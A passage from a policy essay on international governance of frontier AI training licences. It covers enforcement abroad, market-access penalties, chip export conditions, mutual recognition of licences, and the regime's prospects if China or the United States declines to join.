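But the episode gave foreign customers a reason to look elsewhere. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued over its loss of access. A government that uses this power often may keep its own developers at home while encouraging other countries to build their own models or buy from rivals outside the regime.

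Enforcing rules that apply to a company wherever it trains also requires inspectors, who would need the host country's permission to enter a data centre. The law can't easily stop employees from resigning and starting a new company abroad, though they would have to find their own chips and money.

### Market access and chips

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a new international organisation that would certify countries whose regulation of AI met agreed standards. To put pressure on uncertified countries, members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from those countries, and restrict exports of specialised chips and other inputs to them. Each country's own regulator would deal with the companies. The standards could include a training licence, although the proposal doesn't depend on it.

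In aviation, a foreign airline's access to the US market depends partly on the quality of its home regulator. The US Federal Aviation Administration rates foreign regulators, and it gave Mexico's a failing grade from May 2021 to September 2023. Mexican airlines couldn't add new flights to the United States during that time, so they had good reason to want their government to fix the problem.

Denying market access is easier with aircraft than with AI. Officials can see an aircraft land, but they can't tell whether a foreign factory used an unlicensed model to design a car part. Members could still ban direct sales of the model to businesses, and large customers would mostly obey. Other people could get around the ban by using a VPN to reach a foreign website or by running a downloaded model offline. Trade agreements might also limit such bans. The penalty would therefore work best against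 a developer that wanted large, legal customers and worst against one financed by a hostile government.

Chip exporters can act earlier, by selling to a foreign data centre only if its operator agrees to check for a licence before hosting a large run, report big customers and admit inspectors. This would help against both a developer that moved abroad and a rival that needed imported chips. The conditions have to cover customers who rent the chips, since the company in the Malaysian case never had to import them into China.

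Export conditions don't affect chips that a country already has or can make itself. They also become less effective over time, because a buyer shut out of the market has more reason to smuggle chips or fund a domestic industry, and China has been funding its own for years. A rule that delays a rival by a year or two could still be useful if members use the time for safety work.

### Recognising each other's licences

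Mutual recognition, in which members accept each other's licences, would remove the need for consecutive reviews. Two 12-week reviews would become one, saving the developer nearly three months per run. In the example above, that saving alone is longer than the delay at which a developer would break even by leaving.

Mutual recognition of licenses creates a smaller version of the original problem, because developers will apply to whichever member is quickest or most lenient. The members would need a common minimum standard, shared inspection reports and a way to suspend recognition of a weak regulator's licenses. They could also require a developer to apply where it has its headquarters or its main cluster.

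Recognizing a review done outside the regime needs even more care. Australia is convenient for American drug companies because the FDA accepts foreign trial data. This does limited harm, since the FDA still examines the drug before anyone can sell it. But examining a model after its training run would be too late to prevent it from being stolen or escaping during the run.

### If a major power stays out

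If the United States and its allies joined but China stayed out, the regime would still cover most frontier developers, but its delays would have to fit within their lead over China. The AI Futures Project's estimate implies that a one-off delay of two months would use up between a quarter and a half of that lead. The security inspection would become more valuable, since a determined rival could otherwise steal models it couldn't train, but time spent waiting in a queue would be harder to justify.

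Members could still seek a narrower agreement with China, for example on reporting very large runs or dangerous accidents. Each side would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would readily open its data centres to inspectors. Without that proof, relying on the other side's promise to wait before training would be risky.

The regime would be much weaker if the United States stayed out. Most frontier developers and the main chip designer would be outside it, and the seabed case shows how little a large membership can do when a powerful non-member offers its own permit. Europe, Britain, Japan and others could license the few large runs on their own soil and put conditions on access to their markets. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory restrict supplies, but this is unlikely because both depend on the United States. Members would review most frontier models only when they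 were finished and about to be sold, after the period in which a training licence was supposed to prevent their theft.
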